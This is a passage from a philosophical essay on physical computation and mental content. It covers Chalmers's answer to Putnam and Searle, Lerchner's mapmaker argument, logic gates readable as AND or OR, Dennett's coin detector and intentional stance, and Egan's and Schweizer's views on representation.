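Now let the left half of the rock stand for the left digit and the right half for the right digit. During the first four minutes, the left half goes through states l1, l2, l3 and l4, and the right half through r1, r2, r3 and r4. To match the counter, l1 and l2 must count as 0, and l3 and l4 as 1. On the right, r1 and r3 must count as 0, and r2 and r4 as 1.

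Suppose the left half had been in l1 while the right half was in r2. That combination counts as 01, so the next state should be 10, and the left half should go into a state that counts as 1. But if it carries on as it did before, it will go into l2, which counts as 0, and the count will be wrong. In a real counter the digits are connected, as they are in the adding machine, where a tooth on each wheel moves the next wheel. If the rock has no such connection, the mapping can't supply one.

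A program like WordStar has vastly more parts than this counter, so a system running it must get many more combinations right. Chalmers says Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar. A pattern in the wall's molecules may match one session of typing, but the wall would not have responded properly if the typist had pressed a different key.

The definition still allows some trivial implementations. Every object implements a one-state automaton, and most objects implement some two-state automaton. Imaginary systems in which every part keeps a complete record of what every other part has done also satisfy the definition, but one with only three parts triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. Chalmers thinks that even these systems shouldn't count, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, though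 he doesn't work out the details. The requirement for separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move stored values from one place in memory to another. The definition is therefore unfinished, but these gaps don't support the claim that a wall runs WordStar.

Searle's claim about observers needs a separate answer. Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose which of several automata to mention in describing a system, but whether the system implements any of them is a matter of fact. The definition requires only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone has thought of it. Similarly, there may be a one-to-one pairing between the cups and saucers in a cupboard that no one has opened for years. Searle is right if he means that we choose our descriptions, though we also choose our descriptions of carburettors. But if he means that a laptop would have no computational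 structure unless someone assigned it, Chalmers's conditions give good reason to disagree.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes here in his own name, revived the claim about observers in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no computer program could produce consciousness. We can set out the argument as follows:

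1. A computation is a series of transitions between members of a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
2. Quantities like voltage vary continuously, and nothing in the physics sorts them into symbols.
3. So someone has to do the sorting. This "mapmaker" needs concepts, which come only from experience.
4. So computation presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner distinguishes discretization from alphabetization, which he says only a mapmaker can perform. People often conflate the two. Discretization is a physical fact, such as a transistor settling at 5 volts and staying there, as it may do. Alphabetization is the further step of treating that voltage as the symbol 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it does not affect the computational description because someone has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol.

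Steps 1 to 3 concern computation and step 4 concerns consciousness, so one can accept the first three and still doubt the fourth. Someone who thinks minds depend on computation can say they depend on the causal organization that a computational description picks out. On this view, brains had that organization before anyone described it, just as a coastline exists before anyone maps it. Lerchner's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical make-up.

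Chalmers's conditions weaken the claim that computation needs a mapmaker. Lerchner takes his definition of implementation from the literature that includes Putnam and Chalmers. On his version, a system implements a computation if its physical states map onto the abstract states and the next physical state maps onto the next abstract state. This omits Chalmers's conditions on what the system would have done in other circumstances and on its separate parts. Without those conditions, it is easy to think that a mapping is up to the person who makes it.

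With them, the sorting of voltages looks much less arbitrary. Engineers decided that 2.0 and 2.1 volts should count as the same symbol, but they also built circuits that respond to both voltages in the same way and to a much higher voltage differently. How the circuits respond is a physical fact that would still hold if the engineers were gone. If we sorted the voltages differently, the circuit's transitions would usually not match the program for inputs it hasn't yet received.

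Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, he says, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. But such a device is a wind-up toy in Chalmers's sense, and everyone agrees that wind-up toys fit many descriptions. The melody and the share prices may not be different computations. If they have the same transitions and differ only in what they are taken to represent, Chalmers would count them as one automaton.

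Lerchner anticipates a reply of this kind from Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines computation without mentioning representation. For Piccinini, a system computes by manipulating "digits", which are physical states that the system's own organization distinguishes. Lerchner objects that this account still relies on a mapmaker without acknowledging it, and cites Mark Sprevak for the point that someone outside the system must still specify the relevant states to fix a mechanism's computational identity. This is a fair objection to the idea that physics determines a single computation that a system performs. Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, and even an ordinary logic gate fits more than one description. But Lerchner needs the stronger claim that there is no computation at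 all without a mapmaker. A laptop may implement several automata without anyone's help and still not implement most others.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and a co-author, 2026) sides with Lerchner but points out that Searle and several others made these claims before him. It answers the objection that the critique applies only to an outdated kind of computationalism by arguing that physical facts alone still don't determine how to divide a system into states, where its boundary lies or which mapping to use. Chalmers could agree and add that, once someone has made these choices, the physical facts determine whether the system's transitions match the program's. The wall's transitions don't match under any choices that anyone is likely to find.

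Less sympathetic critics say that Lerchner assumes what he needs to prove by defining concepts so that only a conscious being can have them. Lerchner considers the suggestion that a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups without labels, forms concepts without experience. He replies that the algorithm finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, and that a concept of red needs experiences of red to unite its instances. This reply mostly restates his view of concepts rather than defending it.

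Critics also ask why the mapmaker couldn't be a computational process in the brain. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, and that it doesn't choose how to divide up its surroundings. Its metabolism, he says, filters a continuous environment into discrete states without any inner reader. This answer weakens step 2 of his argument. If a metabolism can sort continuous quantities without an interpreter, then physics does sometimes sort them, and Lerchner has to explain why the thresholds in a circuit can't. He could reply that only the organism's sorting matters to the organism, but that claim about life or experience, which may be true, doesn't show that the circuit isn't computing.

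### What the computation is about

Even if Chalmers is right that there are facts about which automata a system implements, those facts don't settle what the system's states represent, because an automaton's table lists only its own states, inputs and outputs. For example, a device might add one to a stored number when it receives a pulse on one wire and subtract one when it receives a pulse on another. It could be keeping track of the visitors in a museum or the bottles in a cellar, and it would implement the same automaton in either case.

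Lerchner says that without a mapmaker a clock is only metal in motion and contains no time. But the minute hand turns twelve times for every turn of the hour hand whether or not anyone looks, so some of the clock's structure exists without us. The position of the hands may well require someone, or at least some further fact, to mean three o'clock.

In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Paul Schweizer accepts that the formal procedure determines which computation a system performs, but says that any formal system has arbitrarily many interpretations. Because a machine can follow its rules without any interpretation, he concludes that content is at most a convenient gloss that theorists add. Lerchner similarly says that a computer would go through the same physical operations even if its symbols referred to nothing.

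Both are right that the content doesn't move any electrons. But Schweizer's conclusion follows only if nothing outside the formal procedure can determine content. The counter in the museum gets its pulses from turnstiles, and the one in the cellar gets them from a sensor on the wine rack. The two devices implement the same automaton, but their states have different physical causes. Lerchner accepts that sensors can connect a robot's internal symbols to things in the world, and denies only that this gives the robot experience. If such connections are enough for content, a robot could represent its surroundings without a mapmaker, whether or not it was conscious.

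Like the adding machine's dispositions, implementation provides no standard of error. If a loose wire stops the museum's counter from subtracting, the counter perfectly implements a different automaton. We can't establish that its number of visitors is wrong, even from the transitions it would have made in other circumstances.

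## A logic gate that can be read as AND or as OR

Chalmers's conditions give good reason to deny that a wall runs WordStar, but they allow a physical system to carry out more than one computation. The simplest examples are logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build digital computers. A gate takes inputs and produces an output, each of which counts as 1 or 0, usually standing for true and false. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

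Suppose a shop has a front door and a back door, each with a sensor that outputs 5 volts when the door is locked and 0 volts when it isn't. Both sensors feed a gate whose output is 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts.

| Front door | Back door | Output | If 5 V counts as 1 | If 0 V counts as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
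| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the table for AND, and the fifth is the table for OR. Engineers usually let the higher voltage be 1, but the circuit would work the same way under the opposite convention. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), credit the engineer Ralph Slutz with essentially the same example in about 1950.

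On both readings, an output of 5 volts shows that both doors are locked, and an output of 0 volts shows that at least one is unlocked. The circuit leaves open only which voltage means "true".

Swapping 1 and 0 doesn't always change the function. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is still a NOT gate after the swap. But Fresco and colleagues show that functions unchanged by the swap become very rare as the number of inputs grows. They make up four of the 16 possible functions with two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of those with five. This answers the suggestion that only tiny circuits are indeterminate, though the circuits people build are hardly a random sample of the possible functions. For example, one column of a binary adder computes the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. It takes two digits and a carry, and works out a digit of the sum and a new carry.

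### Three voltage levels

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), describes a device that responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat it as an ordinary two-valued gate, we have to group the middle range with the low or the high one.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with low, high = 1 | Middle grouped with high, low = 0 |
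| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Grouping middle with low gives AND, and grouping middle with high gives OR.

The shopkeeper could use the device both ways. Suppose she buys better sensors, which send a low voltage when a door is open, a middle voltage when it is shut but unlocked, and a high voltage when it is locked. She uses the AND pattern by connecting the device's output to a lamp that lights up only at high voltages, so the lamp shows that both doors are locked. She could also use the OR pattern by connecting the output to a heater that runs at middle and high voltages, so that it runs if at least one door is shut and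 switches off when both are open.

### Grouping and labelling

These examples involve two choices. The first is how to group physical states into types, and the second is what to take those types to stand for, such as true or false. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir call the problem raised by the first choice functional indeterminacy and the problem raised by the second interpretative indeterminacy. They think philosophers often confuse the two choices.

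AND and OR don't show the difference between changing the grouping and swapping the labels very well, because swapping the labels is enough to turn one into the other. A second three-level device shows it better. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If we group middle with low and count high as 1, the device computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If we group middle with high instead, it computes OR. Swapping the labels on XOR gives a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs match, not OR, so the choice between XOR and OR depends on the grouping.

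Shagrir combines the two devices into one machine that feeds both the same pair of inputs. If middle is grouped with low, the machine is an adder. The first device supplies the left digit of a binary sum and the second supplies the right digit, so two inputs of 1 produce 10, which is binary for 2. If middle is grouped with high, both devices are OR gates, and the same inputs produce 11.

Relabelling can also turn addition into multiplication. Suppose a device takes 2 and 3 and gives 5. If we relabel each number x as 2<sup>x</sup>, the same device takes 4 and 8 and gives 32, their product. Slide rules work this way, since the user adds two lengths but reads numbers off a logarithmic scale. Labelling must have some limit, or a very simple device would count as solving problems that no computer can solve. Papayannopoulos and colleagues don't try to say where the limit is.

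### Why the conditions that exclude the rock don't help

The three-level device meets Chalmers's two conditions, on untested circumstances and on separate parts, whichever grouping is used. Its table covers every combination of inputs, including any that no one has tried, and its two inputs arrive on separate wires. The groups are also natural, unlike Putnam's, because each is an unbroken range of a single physical quantity.

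Chalmers's conditions exclude some groupings of the device's voltages. If we group high with low and leave middle on its own, two inputs from the first group sometimes give an output in that group (high and high give high) and sometimes don't (high and low give middle). A logic gate always gives the same output for the same inputs, so this grouping doesn't describe one. But two of the groupings that the conditions allow give different functions.

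Shagrir had already made this point in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), where he accepts for the sake of argument that Putnam and Searle were wrong about rocks and walls. In the 2022 book he adds that, for an automaton of any size, we could build a system from three-level devices that implements both it and another automaton with the same number of gates. He allows that most physical systems may implement only one automaton of a given complexity, so how often brains implement more than one is an empirical question. Chalmers accepts that a system can perform several computations and doesn't think this is a problem.

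### Content as the deciding factor

Shagrir thinks that the problem does need solving, because when we classify systems by what they compute, we usually count only one of the automata they implement. Suppose two clerks add with different machines, one of which also implements a pair of OR gates if its voltages are grouped differently. We would still say that the machines perform the same computation. But if the clerk with that machine started using it for a job that depended on the OR gates, we would stop saying so. Shagrir argues that the content of a machine's states determines which automaton counts. If low and middle voltages share one content and high voltages have another, then low and middle are grouped together. This is the semantic view of computation, although Shagrir thinks that *implementing* an automaton has nothing to do with content.

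The semantic view makes it harder to explain where content comes from. If a system computes AND rather than OR because of what its states represent, then a theory of representation can't start from the fact that it computes AND. Shagrir accepts that nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of content yet, and says his view doesn't depend on one.

The choice between theories of content matters for the shop, though. The sensors carry information about whether a door is open, shut or locked, so a simple causal account gives the three voltages three different contents. This doesn't favour AND or OR. We get AND only if low and middle voltages both mean "not locked", and the obvious reason for saying so is that the lamp responds to them in the same way. In that case, the lamp's response seems to determine which function the gate computes, which is the role Shagrir wants content to have.

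Frances Egan makes a similar complaint about an example in Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, where a gate connects two pressure sensors to a robot arm. In one arrangement, high voltages represent contact, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In another, low voltages represent contact, and the arm moves only if both are touched. The gate is the same, but Shagrir thinks OR explains the arm's movements in the first case and AND in the second, because of what the voltages represent. Egan, who regards content as a gloss on computational theories, replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference consists of causal facts about voltages. She says that describing how the gate behaves at each voltage fully specifies the computation.

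Egan is right that an engineer with a wiring diagram could predict the arm's movements without mentioning representation. But the diagram has to include the sensors, so facts outside the gate determine whether AND or OR is the more useful description. On a causal or functional account of content, some of those facts might also give the voltages their content.

### Computation without 1s and 0s

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) agrees that a gate is neither AND nor OR until someone assigns truth-values to its voltages. But he argues that the gate still performs a definite computation, because he identifies the computation with the pattern of voltages. The shop's first gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, and its mirror image outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. People could use either gate for AND, but we can easily tell the two apart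 in the same circuit. Similarly, the three-level device performs the computation that its full table of three voltages describes, and we don't need to group the voltages any further.

This makes computation independent of interpreters, but Dewhurst admits that it has odd consequences. Whether a device computes AND or OR is no longer a fact about its computation. An adder with two voltage levels doesn't perform the same computation as one with three, though he says they can share an algorithm. His view may even imply that no two devices perform the same computation, because no two are physically identical. Dewhurst is unsure how to answer this, and suggests either relying on experts to say which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion. Fresco and colleagues object that, on his view, an electrical gate can't compute the same function as one that runs on water pressure, or as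 another electrical gate that uses different voltages.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids the problem about water by ignoring the voltages and keeping only how the three types of state combine. A hydraulic device with the same pattern would then perform the same computation. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, he also reverses Shagrir's order of explanation, arguing that we should identify computations without mentioning content and then use them to help explain what states represent. This is attractive for anyone who hopes to explain content in physical terms, but they can start only from the claim that the shop's device has three types of state that combine in a certain way, not from the claim that it computes AND. His view also relies on systems having purposes, so it needs an account of where purposes come from.

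### The wider mechanism

Piccinini, whose definition of computation also leaves out representation, concedes that Shagrir's device performs several computations. Which one matters depends on what the device is connected to. This seems natural in the case of the shop, where the device works as an AND gate for the lamp and as an OR gate for the heater.

If this is right, we can't discover what a component computes by examining the component alone. A three-level device lying unconnected in a drawer would have no single computation that mattered. The lamp settles how to group the voltages but not which group is 1, because an unlit lamp shows that at least one door is unlocked as reliably as a lit one shows that both are locked.

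We could try to settle the labels by examining a larger part of the system, but Shagrir points out that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system. Some philosophers then appeal to the environment or to the task the system performs. If the shopkeeper chooses the task, the labels depend on her. For a brain, the task would presumably have to come from evolution or learning.

Fresco and colleagues are mainly concerned with brains. They argue that a neuroscientist who shows that a neural structure's behaviour fits a function also needs a reason to prefer that function to the others that fit. Their example is a neuron that helps a locust escape from approaching objects. One of its inputs reflects how quickly the object's image is growing on the retina, and another reflects the image's size. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues spent more than 20 years investigating how the neuron combines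 these inputs. They found that simple addition didn't fit its firing rates. Instead, the parts of the neuron that receive the signals compress them, roughly by taking logarithms. The neuron then adds the compressed signals, and the part that produces its output roughly reverses the compression. Adding logarithms and then reversing the compression amounts to multiplying the original signals.

This evidence gives good reason to say that the neuron as a whole multiplies, which resolves a case of underdetermination. But Fresco and colleagues think that the middle region, where the signals meet, remains indeterminate. It adds if we read its inputs as plain quantities and multiplies if we read them as logarithms. The surrounding parts use the multiplication, and in another task, perhaps one involving objects moving away, other parts might use the addition. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains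 may save resources by using one structure for several purposes, but don't claim to have evidence that this happens.

They say that it is indeterminate which function a system computes, but also that a single system computes both. These are different claims. If the shop's device computes AND for the lamp and OR for the heater, then it determinately computes both, just as a coat can keep out both wind and rain. The case is indeterminate only if there has to be a single right answer about which function the device computes. Shagrir mostly assumes that there is one in a given context, though he allows for exceptions. Chalmers doesn't assume this, which may be why he isn't worried.

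### Causes and consciousness

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computations are insensitive to content, as Schweizer and Lerchner do, but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. They appeal to the fact that a single physical state can realize several formal structures. Shagrir's earlier book suggests how this might make content relevant. If we hold a machine's computational states fixed and change what they represent, nothing else changes. But changing the content can also change how the voltages are grouped, which gives the machine different computational states. If what a system computes helps explain what it does, then content helps explain that too.

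This would make content relevant to a good explanation, but a critic can still say that the lamp lights because of the voltage, however we group the voltages. A reply would have to show that the computation itself is a cause and not just a useful description of one. Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral on how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, so their argument probably won't persuade someone who thinks that only the voltages cause the lamp to light.

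The gate also appears in debates about conscious machines. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify 14 objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, without taking sides. They sort the objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithms or its physical make-up, and rate their force from 1 to 3. An objection of degree 1 challenges the view that computation determines consciousness but leaves conscious digital machines possible. An objection of degree 2 makes such machines seem unlikely, and one of degree 3 implies that they are impossible.

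They use the two-level gate to illustrate an objection about algorithms, which they rate at degree 2. On many theories, consciousness depends on representations. But if a gate computes AND or OR depending on who or what uses its output, then representation may depend on users too. It would be strange if a system's own experience depended on someone else's use of it.

Campero and colleagues use the gate again for a degree 1 objection about physical make-up, which is close to Maudlin's worry that experience shouldn't depend on what a system would have done. The gate is an odd example for this objection, because it would do the same thing with every possible input whether we read it as AND or as OR.

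Someone who thinks machines could be conscious might answer the objection about users by adopting Dewhurst's view that a pattern of voltages is a computation whether or not anyone uses it. But people who think machines could be conscious usually also believe that the same program could produce the same experience on very different hardware. Dewhurst's view makes it hard to say what two machines with different hardware running that program would have in common.

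## A coin detector moved to another country: content assigned by users and interpreters

In the mid-1980s, Daniel Dennett came up with the example of a soft-drink machine in the United States that contains a device for checking coins. If an object has the weight, diameter, thickness and material of a quarter, the device goes into a state, which Dennett called Q, that lets the customer have a drink. It is natural to say that Q means "a quarter has just gone in", and that the device makes a mistake when a metal slug of the right size puts it into Q.

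Nothing in the physics makes accepting the slug a mistake, because such slugs trigger Q by the same laws as quarters. The makers could have used a stricter test, but beyond a certain point a better detector costs more than the stolen drinks. They wanted it to accept quarters, and Dennett says only this shared purpose makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. The quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have their own design and lettering, but American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa that triggered Q in the United States would have been a slug, but in Panama it is the right coin and the US quarter is the slug. Nothing inside the device has changed, and it is physically just like one built to order for Panamanian coins.

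Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, says that the timing of the change depends on how the device came to be in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q correctly represents quarter-balboas from the first coin. If the device arrived by mistake, its first Panamanian coin produces a state that means nothing, though someone may soon notice that the device is useful and give it a new function. A memory wouldn't settle what the state means. Dennett imagines a counter that stands at 1,435,792 when the device leaves the United States, but moving to the next number doesn't determine which currency is being counted.

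In the first version of the story, the franchise's choice settles what Q means, so the case shows that Q's content is not internally fixed, but not that it is indeterminate. The stray device is a better candidate for indeterminacy, since its makers' purpose favours quarters and its new surroundings favour quarter-balboas. Dennett thinks that no further fact decides between them, and few people would mind if that were true of a coin detector.

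### Whether people are in the same position

Dennett had offered the vending machine to Jerry Fodor and other philosophers as a simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant, because John Searle was right that artefacts have only derived content. According to Dennett, Fred Dretske and Saul Kripke would also agree with Searle about the detector but say that people are different. Suppose someone takes Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, called schmorses, and Jones sees one through a window. These philosophers think that either he mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or he correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse, however hard it is to find out which. Dennett thinks the case is no different from the detector's.

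He supports this with a story about a robot. Someone who wants to see the year 2401 hibernates in a capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection for four centuries, so she builds a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find fuel, foresee dangers, and compete or cooperate with robots guarding other sleepers. It works out its own goals, and another robot might even persuade it to take up a project that harms her.

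On Searle's view, the robot's plans are about fuel only in the derived sense in which Q is about quarters. Dennett replies that we resemble the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. If the robot has only derived content because it exists to protect someone else's interests, our content seems to be derived too.

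Dretske responded that an artefact could acquire original content by learning, though it couldn't have any when first switched on. Dennett answers that if trial and error can give a state its content during one robot's lifetime, natural selection can do the same over the lifetime of a species. He also borrows Fodor's objection that Dretske must draw a line between the period when a state is acquiring its content and the period when it can be mistaken, and that any such line looks arbitrary.

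Part of this disagreement is about the word "derived". Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If derived content is content that someone assigns, then the content selection gives us isn't derived, because nobody assigned it. It would be original but not internally fixed.

The remaining disagreement is about determinacy. Dennett holds that when two accounts of a state's function have equally good support, there is no fact about which is right, whether the state belongs to a person or a detector. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane, and they know no chemistry. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, they are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. Dennett thinks that nothing about the tribe or its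 past determines which of these the word means.

This is a plausible verdict on "glug", but it doesn't generalize easily. The tribe has no doubt that glug is a gas rather than a fish. Dennett's argument supports some indeterminacy at the edges of what people mean, and how much depends on how finely a history of use or selection can distinguish between functions.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's positive view starts from three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works it out from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the program works as its designers intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as wanting to win and knowing the rules, and asks which move it ought to make. Only the intentional stance is much use to an opponent. Dennett holds that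 anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything does.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that this is not a recommendation to pretend. He considered grids of dots that show a row of black and white bars, with some of the dots switched at random. One can describe such a grid by listing every dot, or more briefly by saying "bars, except at these places". According to Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description of this kind exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour. A woman who wants to catch the 8:15 train will reach the station by then whether she walks, cycles or calls a taxi. Her body moves very differently in the three cases, and someone who predicted its movements particle by particle would miss what the cases have in common.

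Critics have attacked the suggestion that content depends on a stance we are free to adopt or not. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes much of this criticism as intemperate. If patterns are real in Dennett's sense, the critics are partly mistaken, because whether the stance works does not depend on whether we adopt it. The woman would go on catching her train even if everyone stopped thinking about her desires.

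Two interpretations may work equally well, though. In a noisy grid, one person may see a simple pattern with many errors, while another sees a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Dennett accepts that both may be right, and that two assignments of beliefs to the same person could be equally good in the same way. So the reality of the patterns is not enough to give every state exactly one content.

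### Who interprets the interpreter

If content depends on interpretation, it is hard to see where interpreters get theirs. Here is the regress objection in full:

1. A state has content only if an interpreter assigns it one.
2. An interpreter can assign content only by having thoughts, which already have content.
3. So the interpreter's thoughts need another interpreter, whose thoughts need another, and so on without end.

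Searle and Fodor avoid the regress by rejecting the first premise. They hold that the interpreter's thoughts have original content and that the coin detector's content derives from those thoughts.

Dennett instead ends the chain with a process that has no thoughts. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* takes the quoted phrase from a critic who objected in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin discovered, and that Alan Turing discovered something similar about computing machines, which can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. So the ability to interpret could have come from a process that doesn't interpret anything.

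This stops the regress, but it makes interpreters less important. If natural selection gave a state its function before anyone existed to interpret it, then the function doesn't depend on interpretation, and Dennett's view becomes a functional account that allows some indeterminacy.

A second reply is that content requires only the possibility of interpretation. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, credits Robert Cummins with the observation that a state can be interpretable as standing for something even if nobody ever interprets it. Similarly, a coin can be visible in an empty room. This reply also avoids the regress, since no chain of interpreters has to exist. But it makes content too common, because almost any state can be interpreted in countless ways. Dennett can say that only the interpretations that yield good predictions count, but this again raises the question of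 whether there is a single best interpretation.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan thinks that cognitive science can manage without an answer to that question. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes two kinds of content, and her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr described a filter that takes in the intensity of light at each point of the image on the retina, blurs the image slightly, and measures how the intensity changes from place to place. In mathematical terms, it computes

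∇²(G ∗ I)

where I is the image, G ∗ I is the image after blurring with a bell-shaped function G, and ∇² adds up second derivatives. The result passes through zero where the intensity changes sharply, which often happens at the edge of an object.

The filter's states have mathematical content, because its inputs stand for the numbers that go into this function and its outputs for the numbers that come out. Egan holds that this content is essential to the theory. The filter would compute the same function in an ear, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Her other example is a theory of how we reach for things, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to find his course.

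The theorist also says that the filter represents edges. Egan calls this kind of content cognitive, and regards it as a gloss on the theory that helps readers understand how computing the function enables an animal to see its surroundings. Several contents usually fit the physical facts equally well, and the theorist chooses one for convenience. For example, if a state has too many causes in the world, the theorist may prefer to say that it represents a change in the image.

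Egan illustrates this with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism on Earth enters a certain state when there is an edge. On another planet, where light is different, an identical mechanism enters that state when there is a shadow, which also helps its owner see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. This description is as accurate and scientific as the old one, but sales on Earth collapse because readers wanted to know how they see edges.

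The coin detector fits this account well. It checks the same measurements in both countries, and "quarter" and "quarter-balboa" are glosses for two different sets of customers. A word that covered both coins would be accurate, but it would not interest either group.

Egan's account allows for mistakes, but only relative to a task. In poor light, a shadow may put the mechanism on Earth into the state that we describe as representing an edge. The mechanism still computes its usual function, but this time that doesn't help its owner see what is there, so we say it has misrepresented a shadow as an edge.

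Egan also thinks a computational theory would fail if it did assign its states original content. Such a theory is supposed to explain how physical things come to represent anything, and it can't do so by putting states with the same mysterious property inside the head. In *Content is pragmatic*, a commentary on Nicholas Shea's naturalistic account of representation, she argues that Shea too gets determinate content only by relying on practical considerations.

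### Whether the mathematics is a gloss too

Facchin points out that the interests behind a gloss are themselves about things, which would restart the regress if the gloss were part of the theory. He concedes that this does no harm to the gloss, since Egan keeps it out of the theory, but the same defence isn't available for mathematical content. Egan admits that it is hard to see what natural relation could connect a brain state to a number.

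He argues that mathematical content is indeterminate as well. Suppose a device adds any two numbers from 1 to 9. Its inputs could equally stand for the first nine presidents of the United States, and its outputs for the second to the eighteenth. The operation that takes 7 and 9 to 16 would then take Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. The same physical states match both functions perfectly.

Nobody would explain the device by mentioning Lincoln, and Egan could say that the theory uses numbers because we already understand addition. She does say that mathematical content has a practical rationale of this sort. But then numbers seem to have the same status as edges, since we choose both to help us understand what the device does.

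Shagrir reaches a similar result with logic gates that fit both AND and OR. Egan has written that computational structures are as real as written texts and maps. If the everyday content of a gate's states determines which function it computes, and everyday content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss. If the theory doesn't distinguish between AND and OR at all, the mathematical content is not part of the theory. Identifying the computation with the gate's behaviour at each voltage could keep the computation real, but the choice between AND and OR then looks optional, which is hard to reconcile with Egan's claim that mathematical content is essential. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her realism about vehicles and her pragmatic view of content "uneasy bedfellows".

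Egan could give up that claim and keep most of her view. The theory would then describe a pattern of causes and effects, and "addition" would be our most convenient name for that pattern.

### Dropping content altogether

Schweizer goes further in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*. He reconstructs Franz Brentano's reasoning as two premises and a conclusion: minds have content, no natural process explains content, and so no natural process explains the mind. Schweizer rejects the first premise. Most philosophers who want to resist the conclusion reject the second instead, and try to find a natural relation that fixes content. He thinks the long failure to find one shows there was never anything to find.

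He expects the reply that having content is part of what we mean by "mind", and answers that a definition can't guarantee that anything fits it. The Greeks used "atom" to mean something that couldn't be divided, and physicists kept the word after the things they called atoms turned out to have parts. He thinks consciousness doesn't help either. It may explain why our thoughts *seem* to be about particular objects, but it doesn't show that they are.

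Schweizer doesn't object to talk of representation in a weak sense. If a region of an animal's brain becomes active whenever a giraffe is in view, we may say that the region represents giraffes, just as we may say that a thermostat's metal strip represents the temperature. This usefully describes a correlation, and there is no further fact about what the region represents that could make the description wrong. He calls his position "representation without intentionality". To represent a giraffe in the strong sense, a brain state would have to point to the giraffe, but the causation runs from the giraffe to the brain.

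Schweizer's argument works best against the claim that content is fixed internally. Two objects that look exactly alike produce the same effect in the brain, so nobody could tell from the effect alone which of them caused it. Causal and functional theorists agree. They say the state is about one object rather than the other because of its connections to that object, so they don't need an arrow. Schweizer replies that the outside connections then determine the content, so it doesn't belong to the brain state itself. But he accepts a similar account of public language, on which words refer to things because of the speakers' surroundings and community. He therefore needs a further reason why outside facts can give a reference to a word but not to a brain state. His reason is that a community shares standards for using a word correctly, while no one shares standards for a hidden state in someone's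 brain. That reason fails if a history of learning or selection can supply a standard instead.

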